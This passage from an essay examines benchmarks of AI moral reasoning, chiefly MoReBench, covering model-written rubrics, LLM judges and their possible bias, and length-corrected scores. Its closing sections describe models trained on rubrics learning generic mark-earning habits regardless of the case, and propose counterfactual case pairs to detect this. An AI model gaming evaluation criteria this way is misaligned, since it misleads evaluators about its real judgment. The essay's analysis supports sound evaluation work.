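A score of 70 is also hard to interpret without a human score for comparison, as Zhu and Lazar point out. The specialists' good arguments offer a rough one, scoring 53 and 55 out of 100, lower than any model in the table. The comparison is not fair, because the arguments were only about 500 words long and covered 30 scenarios, and a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. Still, it would be a mistake to read 70 as a mediocre grade when trained philosophers writing at that length scored lower.

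### Long lists and short ones

Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics using the same instructions that the specialists had received. In a sample of 100 scenarios, rubrics by three leading models covered between 84% and 89% of the weighted content of the specialists' rubrics. The models also included many points that the specialists left out, 2.26 times as many as the specialists included and the models left out.

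These results show that models can list relevant considerations very well. They are weaker evidence about judgment, partly because a longer list covers more. In another sample of 100 scenarios, the specialists wrote about 23 criteria per scenario and GPT-5.4 about 36. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, also covered 81% of the human content.

The extra considerations also tended to be about what the researchers call practical wisdom or framing. In one scenario, a music journalist has to decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a beloved band after credible allegations against its singer. Only the human rubric mentioned that another journalist might write the feature anyway and that the rest of the band may have done nothing wrong. The points found only in GPT-5.4's rubric were that the investigation was ongoing, that the journalist's lifelong love of the band might cause bias, and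 that it would be wise to consult an editor. The model's points are good, but several would suit almost any newsroom dilemma. Across all the scenarios compared this way, the models had their largest lead in practical wisdom or framing, with 2,559 points against 542. The humans were slightly ahead on consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 against 878.

Models did much of this grading, which brings back the credentials problem in another form. *MoReBench* uses an open OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120b, to judge whether a response meets each criterion. When the benchmark's developers checked these judgments against those of human specialists, the model scored at least 76 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed and mistaken matches. That is good enough for comparing averages, provided that the errors don't favour one kind of response. Zhu and Lazar used three other models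 to judge whether criteria were general enough. On average, the models approved 60% of the human-written criteria and 81% of the model-written ones. The human criteria may well be less general, but models may also be biased towards criteria that resemble their own. A panel of people who didn't know who had written the criteria could help to settle this.

### Better than the median person?

Seth Lazar co-authored the survey, the experiment with cluttered cases and the reanalysis of *MoReBench*, so these are not independent sources. In the essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar argues that current systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". Lazar also considers the experiment too small, and is sceptical of human raters because a response's length and style often sway them.

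The essay describes a larger test that doesn't use raters. Lazar's group generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000. Models listed the morally relevant features of each case, then listed them again after the researchers added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript or other distractions. The lists hardly changed, although a very small model did badly. Lazar concludes that models can pick out the relevant features despite the distractions, but allows that the test may be too easy to reveal differences between good models.

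This is decent evidence that clutter no longer distracts good models, at least in written cases. It doesn't show that their lists of relevant features are right, because the test compares each model with itself. A model that overlooked the children in Ethan's story both with and without the rain and the train would pass. The test also doesn't compare models with people. According to the essay, models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying relevant features, but Kilov and colleagues' published results don't support this. Philosophers answered only the cluttered cases, and in those cases no model identified features better than even members of the public.

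The claim about the median person is more modest and probably true of one-off written dilemmas. Models from early 2025 matched or beat the best of about five human answers in the standard cases, and much stronger models have replaced them. Lazar is more cautious about whether a model's judgments are consistent across many cases. If a model prefers saving ten lives to some alternative, it should prefer saving a hundred to the same alternative at least as often. On a test of this kind, the best models scored between 70% and 80%.

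### What a rubric leaves open

Even a rubric that rewards good arguments for opposite conclusions can reflect one group's idea of what a good argument contains. Nearly nine in ten of the specialists behind *MoReBench* came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia, and almost three-quarters were men. Reviewers from the same profession will catch a careless criterion more easily than an assumption they all share. Publishing the criteria and weights at least lets outsiders see what they disagree with, which they can't do with a rater's overall impression.

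Style also affects rubric scores, mainly through length. *MoReBench* reports a corrected score, which divides a model's score by the average length of its responses in thousands of characters. A model that scores 70 with 2,000-character responses drops to 35, while one that scores 50 with 1,000-character responses stays at 50. This correction discourages padding, but it penalizes a sentence about the dog's need for exercise as much as a sentence of filler. Researchers could instead give every responder the same word limit, as Choi and colleagues did with their 25-word proposals.

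The biggest risk comes from using rubrics to train models. Snoswell and colleagues want good examples of moral reasoning partly so that developers can train on them, and Lazar thinks it would be easy to improve models' analyses this way. Such training may well improve their advice, but a model rewarded for meeting criteria can learn to name every stakeholder, admit uncertainty and suggest consulting someone, whatever the case. *MoReBench* keeps 500 scenarios private, which stops models from memorising the criteria for those scenarios but not from learning habits that earn marks on any scenario.

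Changing the facts would make those habits easier to detect. Suppose the student wanted to bring a goldfish to college instead of a German shepherd. The size of the room would hardly matter, but buying a letter that the psychologist had refused to write would be just as dishonest. A rubric for the pair of cases could give marks for dropping the first point and keeping the second. A model that still objected to the size of the room would lose marks, even if its answer sounded thoughtful.
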